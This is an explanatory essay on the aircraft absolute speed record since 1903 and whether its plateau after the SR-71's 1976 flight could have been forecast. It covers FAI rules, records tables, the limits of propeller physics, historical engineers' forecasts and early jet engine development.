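# The aircraft speed record since 1903 and whether its plateau could have been forecast

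## What the speed record measures and what it is said to show

The absolute speed record for aircraft is 3,529.56 km/h. Eldon Joersz and George Morgan of the United States Air Force set it over California on 28 July 1976 in a Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird, a two-seat reconnaissance jet, and fifty years later nobody had beaten it. The record is open to any crewed aircraft that takes off under its own power. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), the world governing body for air sports, sets the rules and ratifies each record.

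Before 1976 the record had seldom lasted more than a few years. Rhodes (2011), in *Absolute Blackbirds*, traces the FAI to a meeting of delegates from eight countries in Paris in October 1905. A year later Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first recognised speed record, 41 km/h. In 1976 Joersz and Morgan flew about 85 times as fast. Whether the long plateau that followed could have been forecast depends on why it happened and on what the FAI counts.

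### How the FAI measures speed

The FAI's rules for aeroplanes (2024) accept speeds from two kinds of straight course. On the 3 km course, the pilot must make four runs in alternating directions within 30 minutes and stay within 500 m of the ground. On the 15 km course, the pilot needs only two runs, one each way, and may fly them at any altitude. The aircraft may not lose more than 100 m between the start of the approach and the finish line, so a pilot cannot gain speed by diving.

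The runs go both ways because of the wind. Timing gates measure speed over the ground, so an aircraft that moves through the air at speed *v* with a wind *w* behind it passes the gates at *v* + *w*, and on the way back at *v* − *w*. The average of the two is *v*. (The FAI averages the speeds of the runs. Dividing the whole distance by the whole time would give *v* − *w*²/*v*, which is a little too low.)

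In 1976 the course was 25 km long, and at record speed the SR-71 crossed it in about 25 seconds. Joersz had to stay within 150 feet (46 m) of the assigned altitude. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the two men had flown the course at the same speed on 27 July, but cloud kept the observers from verifying the altitude, so the flight did not count. On 28 July an engine cut out just after they entered the second run, and they were past the far gate by the time they finished the five-step restart checklist.

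A fast flight becomes a record only if it is claimed and documented. The FAI's general rules (2026) require notice of the claim within seven days. The national air sports body then has 120 days to send a complete file, including certificates from official observers. The record becomes final if nobody appeals within 90 days of publication. A new speed must also beat the old one by at least 1%, so the next absolute record must be at least about 3,565 km/h.

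The official figure is therefore a lower bound on how fast aircraft could fly at the time. Several pilots flew the SR-71 faster than the record outside sanctioned attempts, according to Rhodes. The record's date is also a poor guide to technical progress. The aircraft had been in service since 1966, as the FAI's *40 Years Ago Today* (2016) notes, and the Air Force made the attempt ten years later because it wanted something special for the bicentennial of the United States. Officials first considered a flight around the world, then looked for existing records that an SR-71 could break on a typical training sortie.

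### Which aircraft count

The FAI sorts most aeroplane records by weight and engine, with separate groups for piston, turboprop, jet, rocket, scramjet, electric and mixed power. The absolute record goes to the fastest aeroplane of any weight with any engine, so a rocket plane that took off from a runway and flew the course could claim it. Engine rules therefore do not explain why the record has stayed at 3,529.56 km/h.

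The speed record also excludes aircraft launched from another aircraft. On 3 October 1967 William Knight flew the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, at 7,274 km/h, more than twice the speed of the later SR-71 record. Guinness World Records' *Fastest aircraft, rocket-powered* explains that the X-15 flights are not eligible because a B-52 bomber carried the aircraft up and released it. The FAI has only one kind of record for aeroplanes dropped from a carrier, the height gained after release. Air & Space's *Who holds the altitude record for an airplane?* describes the same division for altitude. The absolute record belongs to a Soviet MiG that climbed from the ground to 123,523 feet (37,650 m), although an X-15 had gone far higher. The separation is reasonable because a carrier aircraft supplies the initial height and speed, and spares the designer the fuel, the wheels and much of the wing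 that a take-off requires.

The FAI reserves its aeroplane class for crewed aircraft. Uncrewed aircraft belong to Class U, and spacecraft have separate classes. The record therefore excludes the Hyper-X, an uncrewed test craft that, according to NASA, flew at nearly 5,000 mph (8,000 km/h) in March 2004. It used a scramjet, a jet engine that has no compressor and burns fuel in supersonic airflow.

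The plateau to be explained is therefore limited to crewed aircraft that take off under their own power. It does not imply that speeds in the atmosphere have stopped rising in general.

### The record from 1906 to 1976

The table below gives sixteen of the official records. Twelve come from the FAI's database. The 1913 figure is in its list *Powered Aeroplanes*, and the other eleven are listed under the pilots' names: *Francesco Agello (ITA)* and *Fritz Wendel (GER)* for the last two propeller records in the table, *H.J. Wilson (GBR)* for the first jet record, and *H.A. Hanes (USA)*, *Peter Twiss (GBR)*, *Walter W. Irwin (USA)*, *Joseph W. Rogers (USA)*, *Robert B. Robinson (USA)*, *Gueorgui Mossolov (URS)*, *R.L. Stephens (USA)* and *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)* for later records. The remaining four come from secondary lists, chiefly the Speed Record Club's *Officially Recognised Speed Records*.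 A turbojet is a jet engine whose turbine drives a compressor that squeezes the incoming air.

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Nov 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | piston | 41.3 | Speed Record Club |
| 28 Aug 1909 | Blériot XII | piston | 77.0 | Speed Record Club |
| 29 Sep 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | piston | 204.55 | FAI |
| 4 Nov 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | piston | 429.0 | secondary list |
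| 29 Sep 1931 | Supermarine S.6B | piston | 655.8 | Speed Record Club |
| 23 Oct 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | piston | 709.21 | FAI |
| 26 Apr 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | piston | 755.14 | FAI |
| 7 Nov 1945 | Gloster Meteor | turbojet | 975.68 | FAI |
| 20 Aug 1955 | North American F-100C | turbojet | 1,323.31 | FAI |
| 10 Mar 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | turbojet | 1,822 | FAI |
| 16 May 1958 | Lockheed F-104A | turbojet | 2,259.54 | FAI |
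| 15 Dec 1959 | Convair F-106A | turbojet | 2,455.74 | FAI |
| 22 Nov 1961 | McDonnell F4H-1F | turbojet | 2,585.43 | FAI |
| 7 Jul 1962 | Mikoyan-Gurevich E-166 | turbojet | 2,681 | FAI |
| 1 May 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | turbojet | 3,331.51 | FAI |
| 28 Jul 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | turbojet | 3,529.56 | FAI |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the course and the altitude changed. Prévost set his 1913 record, which other lists give as 203.85 km/h, on a 10 km circuit. In 1934 officials timed four passes between two pylons on a 3 km course, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Fastest Man Alive — in 1934*, and the FAI's entry for 1945 also names a 3 km course. From 1955 the entries name the longer straight course, which pilots could fly at high altitude. Irwin planned runs at 40,000 feet (12,192 m) for the 1958 attempt, according to Vintage Aviation News' *F-104 Starfighter World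 Speed Record*. Air at that height is about a quarter as dense as at sea level and causes far less drag. Flying higher therefore accounts for some of the steep rise in the late 1950s.

The rise was still steep. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, one of a series of case studies of sudden jumps in technology, puts the average gain at 16 mph (26 km/h) a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and at 129 mph (208 km/h) a year from then until 1965. Between 1965 and 1976 the record rose only once, by 198 km/h (6%), an average of about 18 km/h a year. The FAI lists the same engine, the Pratt & Whitney J58, for the YF-12A, which set the 1965 record, and the SR-71, which set the 1976 one. One can fairly date the start of the plateau to 1976, when the last record was set, or to 1965, when the last large gain came.

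Engineers usually give such speeds as a Mach number, the speed divided by the local speed of sound. Sound travels at √(γ*RT*), where *T* is the absolute temperature of the air, γ is 1.4 and *R* is 287 joules per kilogram per kelvin. This gives 1,225 km/h at 15 °C and 1,062 km/h at −56.5 °C, the standard temperature between about 11 and 20 km up. Hanes's 1,323 km/h in 1955 was thus Mach 1.25, the value in Guinness World Records' *1956*, but the same speed near the ground at 15 °C would be Mach 1.08. Joersz and Morgan flew at Mach 3.3. Shock waves, and much of the heating of a fast aircraft, depend more closely on the Mach number than on the speed in kilometres per hour.

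### S-curves and the causes of a plateau

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again until it levels off. Scott Alexander gave the speed record as an example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and used an epidemic to explain the shape. At first few people are ill, so few catch the disease. Cases multiply as each new patient infects others, then growth slows because hardly anyone is left to infect. In the usual model, the logistic function, the growth rate is proportional both to the level already reached and to the fraction of the ceiling not yet reached, so growth is fastest halfway to the ceiling.

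The comparison with an epidemic is weak because aircraft designers in 1930 or 1960 had no figure for the ceiling. In an epidemic, the ceiling is the number of people who can catch the disease, which a doctor can estimate early on. A forecaster who assumes only that airspeed must follow an S-curve can predict that growth will end, but not at what speed or in which year.

That requires knowing the cause of the plateau, and there are three kinds to distinguish: a physical ceiling, a design limit and an economic limit. An ordinary kitchen has examples of all three. No freezer can cool food below −273.15 °C, because the laws of nature allow nothing colder, so that is a physical ceiling. Water in an open pan stops warming at about 100 °C however high the flame, but it gets hotter in a pressure cooker, so the open pan has a design limit. The limit on a household oven, somewhere near 250 or 300 °C,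 is economic. Potters buy kilns that go above 1,000 °C, and manufacturers could sell a hotter kitchen oven, but hardly any cook would pay for it.

A physical ceiling, a design limit and an economic limit would all appear on a graph as a line that goes flat, but they lead to different expectations about what comes next. A physical ceiling is permanent, a design limit lasts until someone builds a different kind of machine, and an economic limit can end when one buyer is willing to fund a faster aircraft. They can also act together, as when a design has reached its limit and nobody will finance its successor. The X-15 is evidence against a physical ceiling near 3,500 km/h for crewed flight in general, but it does not show whether aircraft that take off from a runway face a limit that the X-15 avoided.

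### Alexander's account of the record

Alexander's explanation takes up only a few sentences of an essay mainly about trends in artificial intelligence. It contains four checkable claims about aircraft.

1. *The record passed through three or four generations of technology.* Alexander introduces this as his own understanding and names propellers, turbojets and ramjets. The engine column of the table has only two entries, piston and turbojet.

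2. *Each generation improved until it reached its fundamental limits, and then a better one took over.* If so, gains should have dried up before each change of engine. The step from 709 to 755 km/h between 1934 and 1939, some 6% in four and a half years, fits. But a record can also stall because few people are trying to break it.

3. *The last generation, ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h.* A ramjet has no compressor: it squeezes the air by its own forward speed and burns the fuel in subsonic flow. The FAI files the SR-71's J58 under turbojets, so the level may be right while the engine is wrong. Then the limit would belong to some other part of the aircraft, or to that one design.

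4. *There was no "economic/regulatory will" to develop anything better.* This holds only if a faster aircraft was within reach of the engineers of the day, and if money or permission was what they lacked.

Together, the claims attribute the halt to a design limit and to economics. Alexander also argues in his Astral Codex Ten essay that the halt was predictable, because a smart engineer could have worked out the top speed of ramjets and a smart economist could have seen that no country had reason to pay for the next technology. He names no engineer or economist who did so, and he wrote the essay fifty years after the halt, when the plateau was already visible in the record.

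The economist has a harder task than the engineer. Suppose that in 1976 the chance of a faster aircraft appearing was 2% a year. The chance of fifty years without one would then be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To predict that a fifty-year halt was more likely than not, the economist would have had to put the yearly chance below about 1.4% and expect it to stay there through changes of government, wars and new materials. The engineer also had to be right. If each had a 70% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, both would be right only about half the time.

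### What a forecast has to state

Rhodes relates that after the record flight a maintenance man told Joersz that people would remember it and that "It'll last a long time". He was right, but nobody could have proved him wrong, because he did not say how long. Joersz himself made no forecast, telling Woolen in *SR-71 pilots, crew relive absolute speed record* that "we never gave it much thought".

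A forecast that others can score needs a level, a date and a cause. The level has to refer to a defined record, since 3,600 km/h is a bold ceiling for the FAI's list but an absurd one for the X-15. The date has to cover both when growth will stop and how long it will stay stopped. The forecast also has to say how large a gain counts as growth. Otherwise, a 1964 forecast that the record would stall within two years could be judged a success based on 1965 or a failure based on the 1976 flight.

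Forecasters most easily leave out the cause. Someone who expected the record to stop near 3,500 km/h because no aircraft of any kind could go faster would have been right about the number but wrong about the cause, since the X-15 flew faster. In 1976 a usable forecast might have read: "No crewed aircraft that takes off under its own power will have an FAI-ratified speed of 3,565 km/h or more before 2000, because no government will pay to build one." Anyone could have checked the prediction against the FAI's list on 1 January 2000. Checking the reason takes more work, because one has to find out which faster aircraft engineers proposed, whether they could have flown, and why nobody built them.

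## 1903 to 1939: propeller aircraft and their limit near 750 km/h

On the first powered flight, in December 1903, Orville Wright flew into a strong wind at a ground speed of about 11 km/h. Less than two years later his brother Wilbur flew 39 km at about 60 km/h, faster than the 41 km/h of the first official record in 1906. Propeller aircraft with piston engines set every record from then until 1939. Fritz Wendel set the last of these, 755 km/h, in the Messerschmitt Me 209.

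A propeller aircraft faces two obstacles to higher speed. The power it needs rises with the cube of its speed, and its blade tips approach the speed of sound long before the aircraft itself does.

### Power and drag

The drag on an aircraft is ½ρ*Av*², where ρ is the density of the air, *v* is the speed and *A* is the drag area, the wing area multiplied by a coefficient that is lower for cleaner shapes. Power is force times speed, so the power needed to hold a speed *v* is

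*P* = ½ρ*Av*³.

An aircraft that doubles its speed meets twice as much air each second and pushes it aside twice as fast, so its drag quadruples. It also covers twice the distance each second, so it needs eight times the power. A 10% gain in speed takes 33% more power if the drag area stays the same. The engine has to supply somewhat more than *P*, because no propeller turns all of the engine's power into thrust.

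Before the First World War, designers gained more from lower drag than from stronger engines. The record rose almost fivefold between 1906 and 1913, which at a fixed drag area would have taken about 120 times the power. The strongest aero engine of 1905 gave 50 hp, so this would have required about 6,000 hp, more than any aero engine produced even in 1939. Santos-Dumont's 1906 biplane looked like a row of box kites, while the Deperdussin of 1913 was a monoplane with a smooth wooden shell for a fuselage.

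In the 1920s much of the progress came from the Schneider Trophy, a seaplane race that Jacques Schneider founded in 1913. *Italian High-Speed Airplane Engines* (Bona, 1940) describes how teams first entered standard aircraft, then raised the compression of standard engines, and finally built engines just for the race, and how governments took over when the costs outgrew private sponsors. Floats add drag, but open water offers a very long take-off run, so designers could use small wings that would have needed an impractically long runway.

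R. J. Mitchell designed the S.5 racer for the British firm Supermarine to have less drag than his earlier S.4. According to History of War's *Supermarine S4 to S6*, its frontal area was 35% smaller. Mitchell also replaced the S.4's separate radiators with surface radiators, which carry the cooling water just under the aircraft's skin, for a calculated gain of 24 mph (39 km/h). Bona explains that such savings had to end because the ideal fuselage was no wider than the pilot's body, and Fiat's AS.5 engine of 1929 was already that slim. Papers Past's *Speed in the Air*, a newspaper report of February 1930, records that H. P. Folland, who designed the rival Gloster racer, thought the drag of body and wings was approaching the "irreducible minimum".

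The remaining way to go faster was to increase engine power. Motor Sport's *The Rolls-Royce "R"* describes the development of the engine used in Mitchell's next racers, the S.6 and S.6B. In 1929 the engine produced 1,900 hp at 2,900 revolutions a minute. For the 1931 race Rolls-Royce designed a new supercharger, a pump that forces more air into the cylinders so they can burn more fuel. In April 1931 the engine could not run for more than 20 minutes before something broke. On 3 August the crankshaft failed after 58 minutes at full power, and nine days later a strengthened engine ran for a full hour at 2,350 hp.

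A supercharger also heats the air, and a hot, compressed mixture can explode too early and wreck the engine. Bona's remedy was a fuel that absorbs a lot of heat as it evaporates. Such fuels contain less energy, so the engine burns more of them, but this mattered little on a short flight. For the record attempt on 29 September 1931, George Stainforth's S.6B used a mixture of methanol, petrol and ethanol, according to This Day in Aviation's *29 September 1931*. Its "sprint" engine gave 2,530 hp, according to All-Aero's *Rolls-Royce R Srs* (2025), and Stainforth reached 655.8 km/h.

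Italy responded with the Macchi M.C.72. *FIAT AS.6 Aircraft Engine (for the MC.72)* (Pearce, 2012) describes how Fiat mounted two twelve-cylinder engines one behind the other, which doubled the power without making the aircraft wider. Each drove one of two propellers that turned in opposite directions. The combined engine ran perfectly on the ground but backfired in flight, and Giovanni Monti died in August 1931 when the fuel mixture exploded. The British fuel expert Rod Banks found that the engineers had not fully allowed for the extra air forced into the intake by the aircraft's speed, which left too little fuel in the mixture. Fiat then tuned the engine in a 700 km/h blast of air. By October 1934 a sprint version gave 3,100 hp, and Francesco Agello flew at 709.2 km/h.

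The S.6B and the M.C.72 make a fair test of the cube law because both were racing seaplanes that flew a 3 km course close to the water. The M.C.72 was 8.1% faster. At the same drag area, it would have needed 1.081³ = 1.26 times the S.6B's power, or about 3,200 hp, which is close to the 3,100 hp that Pearce gives. With 3,100 hp, the S.6B would have reached about 702 km/h, so power explains about 46 of the 53 km/h between them. Less drag or a better propeller would explain the rest.

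That split is approximate because accounts of the engines differ. Motor Sport's *Do or die* lists the S.6B at 2,600 hp, and a 1934 report reprinted in This Day in Aviation's *23 October 1934* lists the M.C.72 at 3,000 hp. With those figures, power would explain only 32 km/h of the difference.

Agello's aircraft would have needed about 3,740 hp to match the Me 209's 755 km/h, and about 4,450 hp to reach 800 km/h. A larger engine is also heavier and needs a larger wing, which adds drag. Messerschmitt instead gained speed with a smaller airframe. The Me 209 was a landplane, so it had no floats, and it used steam cooling.

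British designers had similar plans for the Napier-Heston Racer, a 2,450 hp landplane meant to exceed 480 mph (772 km/h), according to Old Machine Press' *Air Racing and Records*. By the cube law, reaching that speed would have required a drag area almost 40% smaller than the M.C.72's.

Designers could therefore still reduce drag in 1939. Progress between 1934 and 1939 was slow partly because of limited funding, as well as physical limits, since the Schneider Trophy races had ended when Britain won the trophy outright in 1931. German firms made a serious attempt in 1939 and broke the record twice in a month, first with Hans Dieterle in a Heinkel He 100 and then with Wendel.

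### The speed of the propeller tip

A propeller blade works like a small wing. Its tip moves forward with the aircraft at speed *v* and at the same time circles the shaft at π*nD*, where *n* is the number of turns per second and *D* is the diameter of the propeller. The two motions are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the tip moves through the air at

√(*v*² + (π*nD*)²).

When an aircraft flies at 755 km/h (210 m/s), its propeller tips stay below the speed of sound near sea level (about 340 m/s) only if they circle at less than √(340² − 210²) = 268 m/s. A propeller 3 m across can therefore turn at no more than about 1,700 revolutions a minute.

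The M.C.72 was already close to this limit. Its propellers were 2.59 m across and turned at 0.60 times the speed of the engine, according to Pearce. At 3,300 engine revolutions a minute, the tips circled at 269 m/s while the aircraft moved forward at 197 m/s. These two motions are at right angles, so the tips moved through the air at 333 m/s, or Mach 0.98 at 15 °C, while the aircraft itself flew at Mach 0.58.

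Engineers knew about the problem long before aircraft flew that fast. Anderson, in *Research in Supersonic Flight and the Breaking of the Sound Barrier*, traces it to the First World War, when aircraft seldom exceeded 125 mph (200 km/h) but some propeller tips already moved faster than sound. In 1918 Frank Caldwell and Elisha Fales of the US Army built a wind tunnel that reached 465 mph (748 km/h) to study the problem. They tested six blade sections and found that above a critical speed, lift fell sharply and drag rose. For one section at a steep angle, the critical speed was only 350 mph (563 km/h).

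In Britain, G. P. Douglas and R. McK. Wood tested whole propellers at high speed. They concluded in 1923 that propeller tips moving faster than those then in use would probably waste a good deal of power.

A propeller blade has trouble even below the speed of sound because air speeds up as it passes over the blade's curved surface. When that air becomes supersonic, it slows down through a shock wave, a very thin layer in which the pressure jumps. The jump makes the flow behind it break away from the surface. John Stack and Eastman Jacobs of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aviation research body, photographed this over a wing section in 1934.

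Thinner sections help, because the air speeds up less as it passes over them. Caldwell and Fales had already found that thin sections had a higher critical speed. But a thin blade still has to be strong enough to carry the engine's power.

The limit on tip speed makes it harder to supply the power that the cube law requires. To fly at 1,000 km/h instead of 755, an aircraft of the same drag area needs 2.3 times the power. But to stay below the speed of sound, its propeller tips can circle at only 197 m/s, down from 268. Shaft power is torque, or turning force, multiplied by the rate of turning, so a propeller of the same size would have to take more than three times the torque. Wider blades or more of them could absorb it but would add weight and drag. The calculation leaves out the extra drag on the wings as they approach the speed of sound.

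The rules of the time kept pilots within about 75 m of the ground, where the air is densest. Flying higher would have reduced drag, and so the power needed at a given speed, provided that the supercharger could keep the engine supplied. But it would also have made the tip problem worse, because sound travels at only 295 m/s at 11 km. At a forward speed of 210 m/s, the propeller tips could rotate at only 207 m/s there before reaching the speed of sound, compared with 268 m/s near the ground.

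### What engineers expected

Early forecasts of a top speed varied widely. Sunday Magazine's *325 Miles an Hour by Air Predicted* revisits a New York Times Magazine article from September 1923, when the record was 236 mph (380 km/h). In that article, some scientists put the maximum for existing types of aircraft at 325 mph (523 km/h), while others saw no limit. Stainforth passed 325 mph six years later.

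Time magazine reported a similar dispute after one of the Pulitzer air races of the 1920s. Engineers led by the aviation pioneer Glenn Curtiss thought aircraft could reach 500 mph (805 km/h) with more power, retractable landing gear and flight at 40,000 feet. Doctors expected sharp turns to limit speeds soon. Such turns mattered in races around pylons, but much less in record attempts on a straight course.

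After the 1929 race, Mitchell also wrote that much greater speeds would be unattainable until propellers could change their blade angle in flight. A blade fixed at the steep angle needed for top speed works badly at take-off. The M.C.72 still reached 709 km/h with blades that could be adjusted only on the ground. Whether that refutes Mitchell's forecast depends on what he meant by "much greater".

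In the 1930s the forecasts drew closer together because engineers based them on the speed of sound. Science News' *600 Miles per Hour Is Limit of Speed for Present Planes* (July 1932) gave the figure (966 km/h) that others would repeat.

Stack made a more detailed calculation in 1933 for a design that Anderson describes as a very streamlined monoplane, with a 2,300 hp engine and a wing that thinned from 18% of its width at the centre to 9% at the tip. Stack allowed for the extra drag near the speed of sound and still calculated a top speed of 566 mph (911 km/h), though Mentour Pilot's *The Supersonic Race* gives about 525 mph (845 km/h). To reach the higher figure near sea level with slightly less power than the S.6B, the aircraft would have needed a drag area only about a third of the S.6B's. NACA did not find a builder for it.

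In 1936 George Lewis, NACA's director of research, showed films from a new wind tunnel to engineers in New York. *Time* reported that at 575 mph (925 km/h) a shock wave broke up the flow over the wing and destroyed its lift, and that the same happened at propeller tips. Lewis gave that speed as the limit for "present wing design", but *Time* told its readers that man now knew where the rise in speed must stop.

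The Otago Daily Times article *Speed of the Future* (1936) objected that the limit held only at sea level and that enormous speeds would be possible in the stratosphere. The thinner air there does reduce drag, but shock waves still limit speed. Lewis's figure is about Mach 0.76 at sea level, and the same Mach number is only about 800 km/h in the cold air of the stratosphere.

In 1937 H. E. Wimperis, president of the Royal Aeronautical Society, gave the fullest argument for a speed limit, reported that August in *Speed in the Air* (Papers Past). He explained that air can move out of an aircraft's way only at the speed of sound, and that the air above the wing reaches that speed before the aircraft does. Near the speed of sound, an aircraft would need about 2,000 hp for every ton of its weight. A contemporary engine of that power would weigh a ton, leaving no weight for the wings, fuel or pilot.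 Wimperis concluded that the maximum speed in level flight "with the present type of engine" was between 500 and 600 mph (805 to 966 km/h).

His figure for engine weight holds up. The Rolls-Royce R of 1931 weighed 1,630 lb (739 kg) and produced 2,350 hp, so a 2,000 hp engine with the same power-to-weight ratio would have weighed about 60% of a ton. But the R was a racing engine that Rolls-Royce had struggled to make last an hour, and Bona estimated that racing engines weighed about half as much per horsepower as standard ones. A standard 2,000 hp engine would therefore have weighed more than a ton.

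The aircraft designer Igor Sikorsky was more cautious. In a lecture that Papers Past's *Aviation's Future* reported in March 1939, he expected 500 mph (805 km/h) to be a practical limit unless someone discovered new ways of generating power. Above that speed, he said, propellers lose efficiency and airflow around the whole aircraft begins to change.

A 1941 calculation in the National Library of New Zealand's *620 Miles Per Hour* illustrates both obstacles. A fighter that flies at 350 mph with 1,000 hp would reach 440 mph with twice the power and 500 mph with three times, almost exactly as the cube law predicts. With ten times the power, the cube law predicts 754 mph, but the article's figure is only 620 mph (998 km/h) because of the extra drag near the speed of sound. The calculation assumes that the 10,000 hp engine weighs no more than the 1,000 hp one.

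Some engineers expected speeds to keep rising. In January 1939, US federal aviation engineers predicted aircraft capable of nearly 1,000 mph (1,600 km/h) "within a generation", according to a newspaper story reprinted in Gizmodo's *Airplanes of Future Will Travel 1,000 MPH (1939)*. The record passed that speed in 1956.

Wimperis and the federal engineers were both right, because they were forecasting different things. His range applied to piston engines, and no piston aircraft has yet set a record above it. But a turbojet aircraft took the absolute record past 966 km/h in November 1945, eight years after his lecture. An engineer in 1937 could estimate the speed limit of propeller aircraft, but forecasting the limit of the absolute record also required judging whether another kind of engine was coming. Wimperis and Sikorsky both allowed for that possibility, but neither gave a date.

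### Propeller records since 1939

The Me 209 held the piston-engine record for thirty years, until Darryl Greenamyer broke it in August 1969. Ten years later Steve Hinton flew a P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter, at 803.1 km/h, according to the FAI's *Steven Hinton (USA)*. Lyle Shelton reached 850.2 km/h in 1989 in Rare Bear, a modified Grumman Bearcat, according to the FAI's *Lyle Shelton (USA)*. That was 12.6% faster than Wendel had flown fifty years earlier.

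Hinton's son, also called Steven, averaged 855.6 km/h in a heavily modified Mustang named Voodoo in September 2017. Smithsonian magazine's *World's Fastest Piston-Power Airplane* gives his first pass as 554.69 mph (893 km/h), but only the average counted. He beat Shelton's speed by just 0.6%, less than the 1% margin usually required. The flight still counted as a record because the FAI had changed its rules and retired Shelton's record, according to Bergqvist's *P-51 Voodoo Becomes Fastest Piston in the World*.

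Even the 12.6% increase overstates the technical progress, because Shelton flew in thinner air. Wendel flew near Augsburg, about 500 m above sea level, and Shelton near Las Vegas, New Mexico, at almost 2,000 m. In a standard atmosphere, the air is about 13% thinner at the higher site, which would make an aircraft with the same power and drag area about 5% faster.

A design limit would explain the slow gains, but they do not prove that one existed. After 1945, governments that wanted speed bought jets, and private owners pursued the piston record with rebuilt wartime fighters. A new racer with a budget as large as those of the Schneider Trophy teams might well have flown faster than Voodoo. The physical evidence for a limit is stronger. The M.C.72's propeller tips were at Mach 0.98 in 1934, and any faster aircraft had to turn its propeller more slowly or lose efficiency.

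Wartime test dives support the same conclusion. The British pilot Anthony Martindale took a Spitfire to about 1,000 km/h (Mach 0.92) in a dive, where gravity added to the propeller's thrust. The airframe could survive a speed that the engine and propeller could not reach in level flight.

Turboprops help to separate the limit of the piston engine from that of the propeller. A turboprop is a gas turbine that drives a propeller. It weighs far less for its power than a piston engine, which largely removes the weight problem that Wimperis described. In April 1960 a Soviet Tupolev Tu-114, an airliner with four turboprops, averaged 877 km/h around a 5,000 km circuit. This remains the fastest official speed for any propeller aircraft, but it is only 2.5% above Voodoo's. The flight is not directly comparable with a 3 km sprint near the ground, because the Tu-114 flew high, in thin air, at roughly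 Mach 0.8. Still, engines that were much lighter for their power did not take propeller aircraft far beyond 850 km/h, so the limit lies mainly in the propeller. The limit is also less sharp than the 1939 record suggests, since Voodoo and the Tu-114 were 13% and 16% faster than Wendel's 755 km/h.

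## 1926 to 1956: the jet engine and the sound barrier

A turbojet has no propeller, so propeller-tip speed does not limit it. Engineers in Britain and Germany worked out how to build one between 1926 and 1939, and in 1945 a jet took the speed record. After that, the main obstacle was the aircraft's shape, because drag rises steeply near Mach 1. In March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised the record from 1,323 to 1,822 km/h.

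### How a turbojet works

Air passes through a turbojet in five steps.

1. The intake slows the incoming air, which raises its pressure.
2. A spinning compressor squeezes the air further.
3. Burners spray fuel into the compressed air. The fuel burns continuously and makes the gas much hotter at nearly constant pressure.
4. The hot gas turns a turbine, a bladed wheel on the same shaft as the compressor. The turbine takes only as much energy from the gas as the compressor needs.
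5. The gas, still above the outside pressure, rushes out through a nozzle much faster than the air came in.

If the engine takes in a mass *m* of air each second at flight speed *v* and expels it at speed *u*, the thrust is

*F* = *m*(*u* − *v*),

ignoring the small mass of the fuel. A propeller works on the same principle but moves more air more slowly.

A piston-engined aircraft loses thrust as it speeds up, because its engine delivers about the same power at any speed and power is thrust times speed. With a propeller that is 80% efficient, a 2,000 hp engine gives 8.6 kN of thrust at 500 km/h but only 4.3 kN at 1,000 km/h, before any losses at the blade tips.

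In a turbojet, the difference *u* − *v* also shrinks as the aircraft speeds up. But the engine then takes in more air, and the forward speed helps to compress it. These effects roughly cancel, so the thrust changes little and the useful power rises almost in proportion to speed. The Welland, the engine of the first Gloster Meteor fighters, weighed 850 lb (386 kg) and produced 1,600 lb (7.1 kN) of thrust, according to *Innovation and Military Requirements* (Perry, 1967), a study for the RAND Corporation. If the Welland kept all that thrust at 1,000 km/h, a piston engine would need about 3,300 hp to match it, slightly more than the two coupled engines of the Macchi M.C.72 produced.

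A jet wastes fuel at low speed because much of the energy leaves with the exhaust. The share that moves the aircraft is 2*v*/(*u* + *v*), where *v* is the aircraft's speed and *u* is the exhaust speed. With an exhaust speed of 600 m/s, this share is 31% at 250 mph (402 km/h) and 59% at 900 km/h.

In 1923 Edgar Buckingham of the US Bureau of Standards concluded that jet propulsion would never be practical. *Exploring Unknown Technology*, a chapter from a history of NACA's Langley laboratory, explains that he considered speeds up to 250 mph and found that a jet would burn four times as much fuel as a piston engine with a propeller. He also assumed the machinery would be as heavy as industrial plant. NACA's engineers accepted his conclusion for more than a decade. In January 1939 Eastman Jacobs had a colleague redo the calculation for 500 mph (805 km/h), and the result favoured further work.

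### Griffith, Whittle and von Ohain

John Barber had patented the gas turbine in England in 1791, but a useful one was hard to build because the compressor uses up most of the turbine's work.

Suppose a compressor squeezes air at 15 °C to four times its original pressure, and burners then heat it to 777 °C. The work done on or by the gas is roughly proportional to its change in temperature, so one can measure the work in degrees. If the compressor and the turbine that drives it are each 65% efficient, the compressor needs 215 degrees' worth of work and the turbine supplies 223, so the engine can barely keep itself turning, with only 8 degrees' worth left over. At 80% efficiency, the compressor needs 175 and the turbine supplies 275, which leaves 100.

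A. A. Griffith of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the British government's aviation research centre, concluded in 1926 that he could design a compressor efficient enough for aircraft. According to Perry, he was the first to treat the blades of compressors and turbines as an aerodynamic problem. Early tests were encouraging, but Griffith wanted the turbine to drive a propeller. In 1930 he moved to a laboratory without a wind tunnel, and the Establishment did no more work on gas turbine propulsion until 1936.

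In 1928, Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force cadet, wrote a college thesis on the future of aircraft. About eighteen months later he thought of using a gas turbine to produce a jet, and in January 1930 he applied for a patent. In *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* (1945), Whittle explained that he was more optimistic than most engineers because he expected large improvements in compressors and turbines and saw that flight itself would help.

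Cold air takes less work to compress. In the example above, with both parts 80% efficient, air at −56.5 °C would leave 143 degrees' worth of work instead of 100. The aircraft's forward motion also compresses the incoming air somewhat, with little loss. In the ideal case, this multiplies the pressure by (1 + 0.2*M*²)^3.5, where *M* is the Mach number, which gives a factor of about 1.5 at Mach 0.8 and 5 at Mach 1.7. Finally, the turbine has to drive only the compressor, so its losses affect only part of the gas's expansion.

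The Air Ministry asked Griffith to assess the proposal, and he rejected it as impractical. Perry considers the rejection fair in many respects, because the design was crude and no available metal could withstand the heat and stress. Whittle let the patent lapse. In 1935 two former air force officers offered to raise money, and in March 1936 they and Whittle formed the company Power Jets with an initial £2,000.

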